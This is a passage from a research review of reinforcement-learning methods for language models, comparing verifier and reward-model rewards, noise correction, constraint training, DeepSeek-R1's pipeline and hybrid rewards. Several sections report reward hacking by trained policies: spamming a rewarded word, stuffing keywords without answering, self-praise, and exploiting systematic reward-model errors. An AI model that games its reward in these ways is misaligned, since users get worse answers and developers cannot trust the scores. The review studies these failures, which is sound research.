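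GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any shift or change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction works there unchanged.

They first flipped exact-match rewards at random on GSM8K and trained small models with Dr. GRPO. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, Qwen3-0.6B scored 65.9% without the correction and 70.6% with it, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. At a lower noise level, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% for clean rewards. The correction can only restore the clean update on average, so something other than removing noise must have produced the extra five points.

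They then replaced the rule with real reward models. They used a threshold to convert each score to 0 or 1, and estimated a single pair of error rates for all prompts from a held-out fifth of the data. The table shows accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO. The first four rows use GSM8K, and the last two use APPS, a set of programming problems.

| Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
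| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The correction helped every time, by up to 6.7 points, but some of the differences may be due to chance. With GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried correcting the rewards and then dividing by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. By their own algebra, this gives the same updates as no correction, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The drop seems to reflect how much two equivalent runs can differ, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as evidence that the method needs both of its parts.

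The Dr. GRPO gains may also have a simpler explanation. When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient from β to Jβ and taking larger steps. For AceMath-7B-RM, the effective penalty falls by 41%. An uncorrected run with a weaker penalty and a higher learning rate would show whether knowing the error rates adds any benefit. Gupta and Joshi also question the setup because it left out clipping. When clipping was restored in a short experiment, the uncorrected noisy run improved by about six points.

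The main obstacle for learned rewards in general is the assumption that errors are random. If a reward model always accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, each one gets a reward of 1.67, the same as an accepted correct answer, and the policy can learn to use the phrase. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates partly from answers they had corrupted themselves by changing numbers or adding bugs, so the estimates may not match the mistakes a policy would find. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, even a correction with the true error rates failed to make up for systematically wrong labels.

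The method also requires each response to be objectively correct or incorrect. The reward models in these tests were learned, but they judged mathematics and code. When annotators disagree about which of two polite emails is better, there is no true 0 or 1 to recover. The correction has carried over to learned reward models on checkable tasks, with modest and uncertain gains, but no direct test on open-ended preferences was found.

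### Rankings of algorithms

Rankings of algorithms are the least likely of these findings to carry over to learned rewards, because they depend on the update rule, the form of the reward and the reward's accuracy together. Even with exact-match rewards, Li found that the ranking changed with model size.

Ackermann and colleagues compared standard GRPO with DPO on summarising posts, where a gold reward model supplied the preferences and judged the results. GRPO won with all four starting models, by 0.5 to 16.3 points. Resetting the reference model in GRPO's KL penalty added another 15.9 points where GRPO's lead was largest, so a detail of the penalty can matter about as much as the choice between the two algorithms.

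The stopping point also matters when the reward is learned, because a policy may already have passed its peak, as GRPO had in the experiments by Umer and colleagues. Such a peak is less likely with an accurate answer check, so comparing algorithms at the end of training is fairer with that check than with a reward model. A useful test would run the same algorithms on the same starting models with both kinds of reward, comparing their results throughout training.

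The table gives the position for each finding.

| Finding with exact match | What it rests on | Evidence with learned rewards | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor | Update rule | Follows from algebra | Yes |
| Dividing by length goes easy on long, bad responses | Update rule | No direct test found | Expected to |
| Training works without a KL penalty | Accurate reward | The penalty added 4 to 9 points with reward models (Ackermann and colleagues) | No, unless something else limits the policy |
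| Dividing by the standard deviation matters little | Binary reward | Removing it added about 4 points (Li and colleagues) | No |
| Discarding groups with identical rewards saves updates | Binary reward | No direct test found | Not in its original form |
| Correcting for known error rates helps | Binary reward, random errors | Gains of 0.1 to 6.7 points on mathematics and code (El Mansouri and colleagues); no direct test found on open-ended tasks | Only for checkable tasks so far |
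| One algorithm beats another | All three conditions | No direct test found with the same algorithms under both rewards | Not to be assumed |

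## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to open conversation, and back?

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model with RLVR on mathematics and another with RLHF on chat requests, and the RLHF copy is better at conversation. The advantage could come from the reward model or from the practice on chat requests. The two methods normally use different prompts, so an ordinary comparison changes both the prompts and the reward.

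Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no chat training, and used 5,000 prompts. The mathematics prompts were competition problems from MATH. The web prompts were questions with short reference answers, mostly in science and engineering. The chat prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied requests without reference answers.

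The verifier for mathematics was exact match on boxed answers, and the verifier for web questions was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that compared the final answer with the reference. The alternative to these verifiers was Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Each run used PPO without a KL penalty and lasted 60 iterations of 1,024 responses.

The table gives percentages. The AIME column averages the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams, and HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how well responses compare with those of older GPT-4 models, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult user requests.

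| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
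| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The trained models scored almost the same on MATH-500. Training on mathematics with the verifier beat training on chat with the reward model by 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The verifier's lead was larger on the competition exams, at 2.6 points.

On AlpacaEval 2, the same two runs are 31.3 points apart. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same mathematics problems adds 4.4 points, and then replacing the problems with chat requests adds another 26.9. But the effect of the reward depends on the prompts, and switching from the verifier to the reward model adds 12.7 points on web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that, apart from the final answer, responses to web questions can vary more than responses to competition problems.

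A verifier can't score the chat prompts, so the experiment can't show what they would contribute without a reward model.

In Yin and colleagues' table, training on mathematics with the verifier raised the Arena-Hard score by 37.7 points, or 71% of the gain from training on chat with the reward model. Their conclusion that gains in open conversation require a reward model is therefore too strong. The verifier runs improved a good deal at conversation, then levelled off well below the best reward-model run.

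Qwen3-8B-Base showed the same pattern. Training on mathematics with the verifier led to scores of 82.4% on MATH-500 and 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2, while training on chat with the reward model led to 81.0% and 63.6%. The chat run also scored higher on the competition exams (15.7% against 13.5%), so the verifier's small advantage there with the 4-billion-parameter model may not be reliable.

### Training on both kinds of prompt

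Yin and colleagues also combined mathematics and chat, either by mixing the prompts in equal halves or by training on one after the other.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, reward model for both halves | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, verifier for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
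| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Mixing kept the mathematical gains and most of the conversational ones. Using the verifier for the mathematics half seems to raise mathematics scores slightly, but repeating the first run with another random seed gave 80.6% on MATH-500 and 14.4% on the exams, which removes nearly all of the difference.

The lower AlpacaEval 2 score with two rewards is harder to attribute to chance, since the two seeds differed by only 1.5 points on that test. But the scaling of the rewards may explain it. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's, and a different divisor could have changed how strongly the chat half influenced training.

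The two-stage runs had twice as much training, so their higher MATH-500 scores aren't purely an effect of the order. Adding a mathematics stage before or after chat training lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by 9 to 12 points compared with chat training alone, but did not lower Arena-Hard scores.

The 61.2% for chat training alone may be somewhat high. That run scored 45.1% two-thirds of the way through training. Otherwise identical runs with two smaller Skywork reward models finished at 54.0% and 53.5%, with slightly higher Arena-Hard scores. All of these are still far above the verifier runs.

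Yin and colleagues report that conversation keeps improving with more chat prompts, with AlpacaEval 2 scores rising from 34.8% for 1,000 prompts to 46.4% for 3,000 and 61.2% for 5,000. They acknowledge that the runs with more prompts also trained for more iterations, and their figures suggest that the extra training mattered more than the extra prompts. The run with 3,000 prompts scored 46.4% after 30 iterations, while the run with 5,000 had reached only 45.1% after 40. MATH-500 accuracy was already 76.4% with 1,000 chat prompts.

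### Abilities already in the base model

When very different kinds of training produce nearly the same gain, the gain may come from something they share. A base model hasn't been trained to answer a request and stop, and any reward that favors finished answers can teach it to do so. The share of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses on Arena-Hard that ran into the 4,096-token limit fell from 25.6% before training to 3.2% after training on mathematics with the verifier.

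The programming scores support the same conclusion. The verifier run's HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems, then rose to 81.1% after five passes. The model can't have forgotten Python and relearned it from competition mathematics. Yin and colleagues attribute such early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.

They tested whether format also explains the gains on MATH-500 by having another model classify the wrong answers. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to between 19.6% and 21.6%, while correct reasoning in the wrong format was rare before and after. This rules out the simple explanation that the model just learned to put its answers in boxes. But reasoning errors included repetitive and otherwise broken output, so they would also fall if the model had only learned to complete its answers.

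Training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. On the three competition exams combined, the base model solved 30 of 90 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 35 for the model trained on mathematics with the verifier and 33 for the one trained on chat. The success rate on a single attempt rose much more in proportion, from 7.7% to 14.3% with mathematics training and 11.7% with chat training. On the 2026 exam, held after Qwen3's release, the base model solved 11 of 30 problems within 32 attempts, more than either trained model (9 and 8).

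The experiments lack a random-reward control. Random rewards made an earlier Qwen model considerably better at mathematics, so this control would have measured how much of the shared gain depends on an informative reward.

The closest substitute is an experiment in the paper's appendix with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from a different family that could already hold a conversation.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
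|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.6 | 54.9 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 46.8 | 56.7 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 56.1 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 56.7 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

With the Llama model, the verifier's large benefit for conversation almost disappears. Yin and colleagues present the Llama results as following the Qwen pattern, and the runs do finish in a similar order. But the results suggest that much of what Qwen's base model gained from mathematics was ordinary assistant behavior, which the Llama model already had. The two models also differ in size and family, which could account for some of the difference.

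Training with the reward model may also improve mathematics because the reward model gives higher scores to correct reasoning, as Yin and colleagues suggest. Using the smaller Skywork models instead doesn't test this, because all three were trained on the same preference data. A direct test would measure how often each reward model scores a correct solution above a wrong one, then train a language model with a reward model that does this badly.

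### Models that reason before they chat

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, but they mainly asked whether a habit learned in RLVR, writing out reasoning before answering, also helps in conversation. They trained models to reason first and then respond to real user requests, with a reward model scoring only the response.

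One study compared GRPO runs with and without written reasoning from six starting points, using Llama and Qwen models. Reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks by 3 to 8 points in every case. So reasoning at length carries over to conversation, at least when a reward model supplies the reward.

Training on mathematics alone gave a different result. In an appendix, Bhaskar and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B to imitate about 6,000 example responses, then trained it for 120 steps on mathematics with a verifier, on chat with a reward model, or on batches that alternated between the two. Each cell gives the score for a model that answers directly, followed by the score for one that reasons first. WildBench scores responses to 1,024 real user requests from −100 to 100 by comparing them with GPT-4's.

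| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0, 18.8 | 26.8, 29.7 | −10.6, −1.6 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 21.5, 24.7 | 25.3, 28.5 | −7.4, −1.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 18.8, 19.4 | 46.7, 52.3 | 33.2, 38.1 |
| Both in alternation | 21.4, 24.0 | 36.6, 39.0 | 28.8, 33.2 |

Training on mathematics left conversation performance roughly unchanged, as with the other Llama model. Chat training raised the MATH-500 score of the model that answers directly by 5.8 points, about two-thirds of the 8.5 points gained from mathematics training. It raised the score of the model that reasons first by only 0.6 points out of a possible 5.9. These results conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that chat training improves mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training does.

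Alternating the batches again improved both skills. Chat scores were lower than with training on chat alone, but the alternating run spent only half its steps on chat.

The measured gain in mathematics also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.6% on MATH-500 before Bhaskar and colleagues trained it further. Imitating their examples without written reasoning lowered the score to 54.0%, and chat training with GRPO then raised it to 65.8%. That is 11.8 points above the score after imitation but 8.8 points below the original model's.

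Chat scores can also improve while accuracy on a knowledge test falls. When Bhaskar and colleagues switched to a newer Skywork reward model, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B did better on all three chat benchmarks. But its accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1% before reinforcement learning to 47.7% after it. With the older reward model, it had reached 61.7%.

### Judge models and short runs

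All the conversation scores so far come from judge models, and a reward model may favor the same kinds of answers as the judge. Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again. With the new judge, training on chat with the reward model still scored higher than training on mathematics with the verifier, but its lead shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard.

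Response length explains little of the chat-trained model's lead. Its typical AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens, against fewer than 450 for the verifier runs. But AlpacaEval 2 already corrects for length, and adjusting the Arena-Hard score for length and formatting reduced the lead only from 15.2 points to 14.2.

Neither check involves people, but Bhaskar and colleagues also ranked three models' responses to 50 WildBench requests in a blind comparison. They preferred the 8-billion-parameter model that reasons first to its direct-answer counterpart 62% of the time. This agrees with the judges, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

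On the full WildBench, the judge scored the direct-answer model well above the third model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, at 33.2 against 16.3. Human readers, however, ranked Llama higher 60% of the time. Fifty requests are too few to settle which model is better, but a 17-point lead with a judge evidently doesn't guarantee a lead with readers. The comparison included no model trained with a verifier, so human evidence for the main contrast is still lacking.

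Overoptimisation is a further worry because Yin and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. They stopped after 60 iterations, while AlpacaEval 2 scores were still rising, so their runs can't show where the scores might peak. On the MBPP programming tasks, the chat-trained model fell from 61.1% to 56.4% over the last third of training, while the model trained on mathematics with the verifier stayed near 61%. The drop may be a sign of overoptimisation, but with 399 tasks it could also be chance.

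Bhaskar and colleagues showed how late an exploit can appear. They added a reward bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". The table shows the share of responses that contained it.

| Training step | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The direct-answer run showed no visible problem at step 40. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, because the batch sizes and algorithms differ, but 60 iterations is short enough that similar exploits could have gone unnoticed. With the ordinary reward, Bhaskar and colleagues found more responses that praised themselves or ended by inviting another question, and both increased more in the models that reason before answering.

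### Widening the range of checkable questions

A broader set of checkable questions might teach conversation better than mathematics alone. For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 short-answer questions from fields such as physics, finance and history, and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that Yin and colleagues later used.

Training on mathematics alone improved Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning in other subjects, and training on a broader set of questions improved it further. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the model's score rose from 47.7% to 56.9% after training on only the mathematics questions and to 58.9% after training on the full set. The broader training made more difference on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. The score there rose from 26.7% to 29.8% with mathematics alone and to 34.2% with the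 full set.

Training with a verifier that recognized far more correct answers improved results only slightly. A rule-based verifier accepted 22% of the answers that Gemini had judged correct, while a trained one accepted 79%. Qwen3-4B scored 58.1% on MMLU-Pro after training with the rule-based verifier and 60.1% with the trained one.

Ma and colleagues didn't test conversation, but Yin and colleagues ran the released 4-billion-parameter General-Reasoner through their own chat evaluation. It scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as their model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, although General-Reasoner was trained on 46 times as many prompts from a wider range of subjects. The additional prompts and subjects did not make up for a reward based only on the answer.

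*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone carries over well to other tasks, including conversational question answering, whereas supervised fine-tuning on mathematics often made models forget other skills. But conversational question answering requires short, checkable answers over several turns, so a model can improve at it without becoming a better writer or adviser.

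Yin and colleagues found similar results for supervised fine-tuning. Training their model to imitate 5,000 worked solutions lowered its MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 65.8%, and it scored 5.2% on AlpacaEval 2 afterwards. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether training on mathematics carries over to chat comes from comparing RLVR with different methods. On chat requests, RLVR on mathematics does better than imitation and worse than training with a reward model.

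### Checkable instructions and the quality of the answer

Training a model on instructions that a program can check, such as "use at least 300 words" or "do not use commas", can make its responses worse, even though such instructions also occur in ordinary requests.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, attached up to six automatically checkable constraints to each request and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model for meeting them. Accuracy on IFEval, a standard test of such constraints, rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. On IFBench, which uses 58 constraint types absent from training, it rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended responses, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

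One response shows how this happens. The trained model was given a word problem about the best price for potted flowers and told to include certain keywords, write at least 972 words and highlight some sections. It wrote the keywords over and over in bold and never worked out the price. When Pyatkin and colleagues also rewarded responses that a reward model scored above average, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score fell back to about 30%.

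*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* found the same trade-off in all five settings it tested, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of constraints met on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of how well responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality also dropped by 1.3 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, so the harm does not come only from awkward compromises made to satisfy new constraints.

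A stronger KL penalty didn't solve the problem. With the penalty that restored the smallest model's original quality, training raised constraint accuracy only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, only on constraints such as word counts, and it scored 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues trained a smaller base model only on mathematics, and it scored 29.9%. The models and settings differ, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a model must at least address the question to answer a mathematics problem correctly, whereas it can satisfy a word count without doing so.

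Chat training can harm checkable instruction following. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with a reward model lowered IFEval accuracy in seven of the eight runs that began after the imitation stage, in one case from 56.0% to 36.4%. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response has avoided commas. Yin and colleagues' finding that chat training preserves checkable skills therefore holds for the mathematics and code they tested, but not for every task that a program can check.

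In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to contradict the harm from constraint training. They took a version of Tülu 3 from before its preference training and trained it on 22,000 requests with about six constraints each. Its IFEval accuracy rose from 68.4% to 84.5%, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the AlpacaEval 2 score barely changed, from 16.6% to 15.5%.

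Their reward instead had two parts, each worth half the score. Code checked constraints on length, format and keywords, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model judged constraints on style and content. A string of keywords would fail the model's check. Peng and colleagues also derived most of their constraints from existing good responses, so a response could meet them and still answer well.

The starting model also matters. Pyatkin and colleagues began with one that preference training had already made good at conversation, so its score had further to fall, while Peng and colleagues began with one that scored poorly. The two Tülu models ended with similar AlpacaEval scores, 21.3% and 22.0%, but the studies' scores aren't directly comparable because they differ by several points for the same released models. Training each starting model with each reward would show whether the judged constraints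 or the weaker starting model accounts for the improvement.

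## Can checkable rewards be extended or combined to serve human preferences?

A developer who wants both correct answers and good conversation can combine two rewards, using a rule to score responses to prompts that have a reference answer and a reward model to score the rest. Yin and colleagues did this on a small scale in their mixed runs. Alternatively, the developer can broaden the checks to cover requests that have no single right answer.

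### How DeepSeek-R1 combined rules and preferences

DeepSeek-AI began with rule-based rewards alone because it considered neural reward models too easy to hack in large runs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was a strong problem solver but a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.7%. DeepSeek-AI therefore started again from the same base model and built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages:

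1. The model imitated a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards improved its reasoning. A new reward measured language consistency, as the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language.
3. The model imitated a larger set of examples, which covered both reasoning and other tasks such as writing.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning used rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general requests.

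| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After stage 4 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

In stage 2, the rule-based rewards added 15 points on AIME, while the Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4. This resembles the Llama results in the previous section, where a verifier did little to improve conversation in a model that could already converse. The large gains in conversation came in stage 4.

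The language reward uses a simple count to stand in for a human preference, though few preferences are this easy to count. The model performed slightly worse with the reward than without it, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

Stage 4 lasted 1,700 steps and used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek-AI found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, so it limited how long it trained on that reward. This is similar to stopping early in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

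The preferences also came from a model. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI collected 66,000 pairs of responses and had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judge each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek-AI kept only pairs with a clear gap in score and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. The judging prompt followed the format of Arena-Hard, so part of the 17-point gain on that benchmark may come from training against a similar judge. DeepSeek-AI trained a second reward model on 106,000 labelled examples to recognise unsafe responses. This model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer.

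No experiment separates the contributions of the new prompts and the new rewards in stage 4. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also did worse on some tests than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rule-based rewards alone. It scored 78.8% against 88.1% on problems from the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad, and 71.5% against 75.8% on graduate-level science questions.

DeepSeek-R1's training pipeline dates from January 2025, so it doesn't show how leading laboratories combine different rewards now. It used no rubric rewards, which *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes as a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers.

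### Replacing the comparison with a model

The smallest change to exact-match rewards is to keep the reference answer but have a model judge whether the response agrees with it. This extends rewards to questions that rules can't check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated that rules could check 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions from other subjects in their collection of real exam questions. The mathematics reference answers averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH.

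Su and colleagues trained a verifier with 7 billion parameters on 160,000 judgments by a model ten times as large. The verifier reads the question, the last line of the response and the reference answer, then outputs yes or no. The reward is either this output or the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". They then used the verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows accuracy with yes-or-no rewards as the amount of training data grows.

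| Training questions | Rule, mathematics | Verifier, mathematics | Rule, college subjects | Verifier, college subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

The comparison used a crude rule that checked whether the response contained the reference text, and a correct response will rarely repeat a 40-word answer exactly. A checker such as Math-Verify would have been a fairer baseline for the mathematics problems. The large model used to train the verifier also graded the final tests. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (kappa above 0.86), so the grades are not arbitrary. But if the large model wrongly accepted answers in a certain style, that style could have raised both the reward and the test score.

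This method keeps an expert's reference fixed and learns only the comparison. That is enough for a question in law or medicine whose answer takes a sentence to state. It doesn't help with the email to the professor, because a good email can differ in meaning from any particular reference. A policy can also learn to exploit the comparison, as one did with the fine-tuned verifier of Huang and colleagues.

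### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Two methods that Gupta and Joshi summarise, VeriFree and RLPR, do not use a verifier. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the training software then computes the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer given that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable receives a higher reward.

VeriFree's reward is the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after its reasoning. If there is only one correct answer, this equals the exact-match reward on average. Suppose the policy is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, and after some reasoning it would give the correct answer, 77, with probability 0.7. If it samples an answer and a rule checks it, the reward is either 1 or 0 and averages 0.7. VeriFree's reward is 0.7 every time, which removes the randomness of sampling the answer.

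A reward equal to the probability the policy gives the reference answer still fails to credit equivalent answers, as exact match does. If the reference is 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1/2 with probability 0.35, the reward is 0.35, although the policy is right 95% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

RLPR averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, which suits longer answers. If the policy gives nine tokens of a ten-token reference a probability of 0.9 each and one unexpected word a probability of 0.01, the product is 0.004, while the average is 0.81. But the average is just as high when the unexpected word is "not", so RLPR can give a high reward to a policy that favors the opposite answer.

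On general questions with human labels, RLPR's reward had an ROC-AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule and 0.69 for a model verifier. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random correct response scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. But probability rewards still score correct paraphrases too low, and when a request has thousands of good replies, almost all of them are paraphrases. Both methods can check more kinds of right answer, but they add no information about which right answer people like.

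### Ranking responses within the rule's verdict

A hybrid reward can use a rule to identify correct responses and a reward model to rank them. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) built such a reward, HERO, in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They found that simply mixing the rule's result with the reward model's score made training unstable, so they kept the score within a narrow range around the rule's result.

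HERO splits a group of responses to one problem into those the rule accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set. With a band of 0.05, the rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and the accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. If three responses give the right sum of primes and the reward model scores them 3, 2 and 1, their rewards become 1.05, 1.00 and 0.95. A response with the wrong sum can't receive more than 0.05, however high its reward model score.

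Tao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate some examples, then trained it on 2,000 mathematics problems. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, specialises in mathematics. Each cell gives average accuracy on tests with easily checked answers, then on tests whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4%, 54.6% | 58.3%, 57.1% | 62.0%, 66.3% |
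| Hard to check | 55.1%, 53.7% | 47.4%, 54.2% | 56.8%, 56.5% |
| Half of each | 55.1%, 54.0% | 56.1%, 58.9% | 58.8%, 64.1% |

HERO came first in every row. A reward model with 72 billion parameters did no better overall than the one with 7 billion, so the structure of the reward seems to matter more than the size of the reward model.

Most of the benefit came from grading the rejected responses. One likely reason is that many of them were correct. On 750 responses to problems with awkward answers, three rule-based checkers accepted only 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model accepted 92% of the correct responses, but also 46% of the wrong ones. HERO can rank a wrongly rejected answer above the other rejected ones but not above an accepted one, so training still discourages that answer whenever the rule accepts another response in the group.

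The rule also fails to limit the reward model's influence when all the responses in a group receive the same verdict. The highest-scored response then goes to the top of the band and the lowest to the bottom, however small the difference between them. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, a band 0.05 wide produces the same advantages as a band 1 wide. The reward model alone then determines the update, which has the same noise problems as an update from eight equally good responses.

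A reward model would be most useful for serving preferences within a group of correct answers, where it could score a clear solution above a muddled one. HERO hasn't been tested for this. Its reward model scores mathematics, and every benchmark measures whether answers are correct.

### Extracting written rules from preferences

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, tried to turn preferences into rules. They gave DeepSeek-R1 256 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, told it which response in each pair was preferred, and had it reason about why. The same model then extracted general rules from that reasoning and merged duplicates, which cut the list to 1% or 2% of its original length. One of the resulting rules is that a response should balance thoroughness and brevity, and another is that it should avoid claims the context doesn't support.

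No program can check either of these rules, so during training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each response satisfied each rule. Wang and Xiong added the rescaled share of satisfied rules to the score of an ordinary reward model. A developer can read or delete the rules, but both parts of the reward still depend on neural networks.

When Wang and Xiong asked the judge the same question 100 times, it gave its more common answer only about 83% of the time. In the training runs, they set the judge to give its most probable answer, which makes its verdicts consistent even when they are doubtful. A policy can exploit a consistent mistake more easily than a random one.

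AutoRule raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 21.6%, from 15.1% for GRPO with the same reward model and no rules. The best baseline reached 16.8%. It's less clear that the extracted rules caused this gain, because the judge's prompt also required a response to be concise before it could satisfy any rule. Versions that dropped this wording, the rescaling or both scored between 14.5% and 16.5%, below the best baseline. A useful control would keep the concision requirement but replace the extracted rules with generic ones.

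Some evidence suggests that AutoRule resists overoptimisation. Over two passes through the data, the win rate of plain GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts began to fall after step 52, while AutoRule's stayed high. The win rate of GRPO tuned to control length also stayed high on those prompts, though it did about 5 points worse on AlpacaEval. Both measurements used only 128 prompts.

### Training a judge by rule

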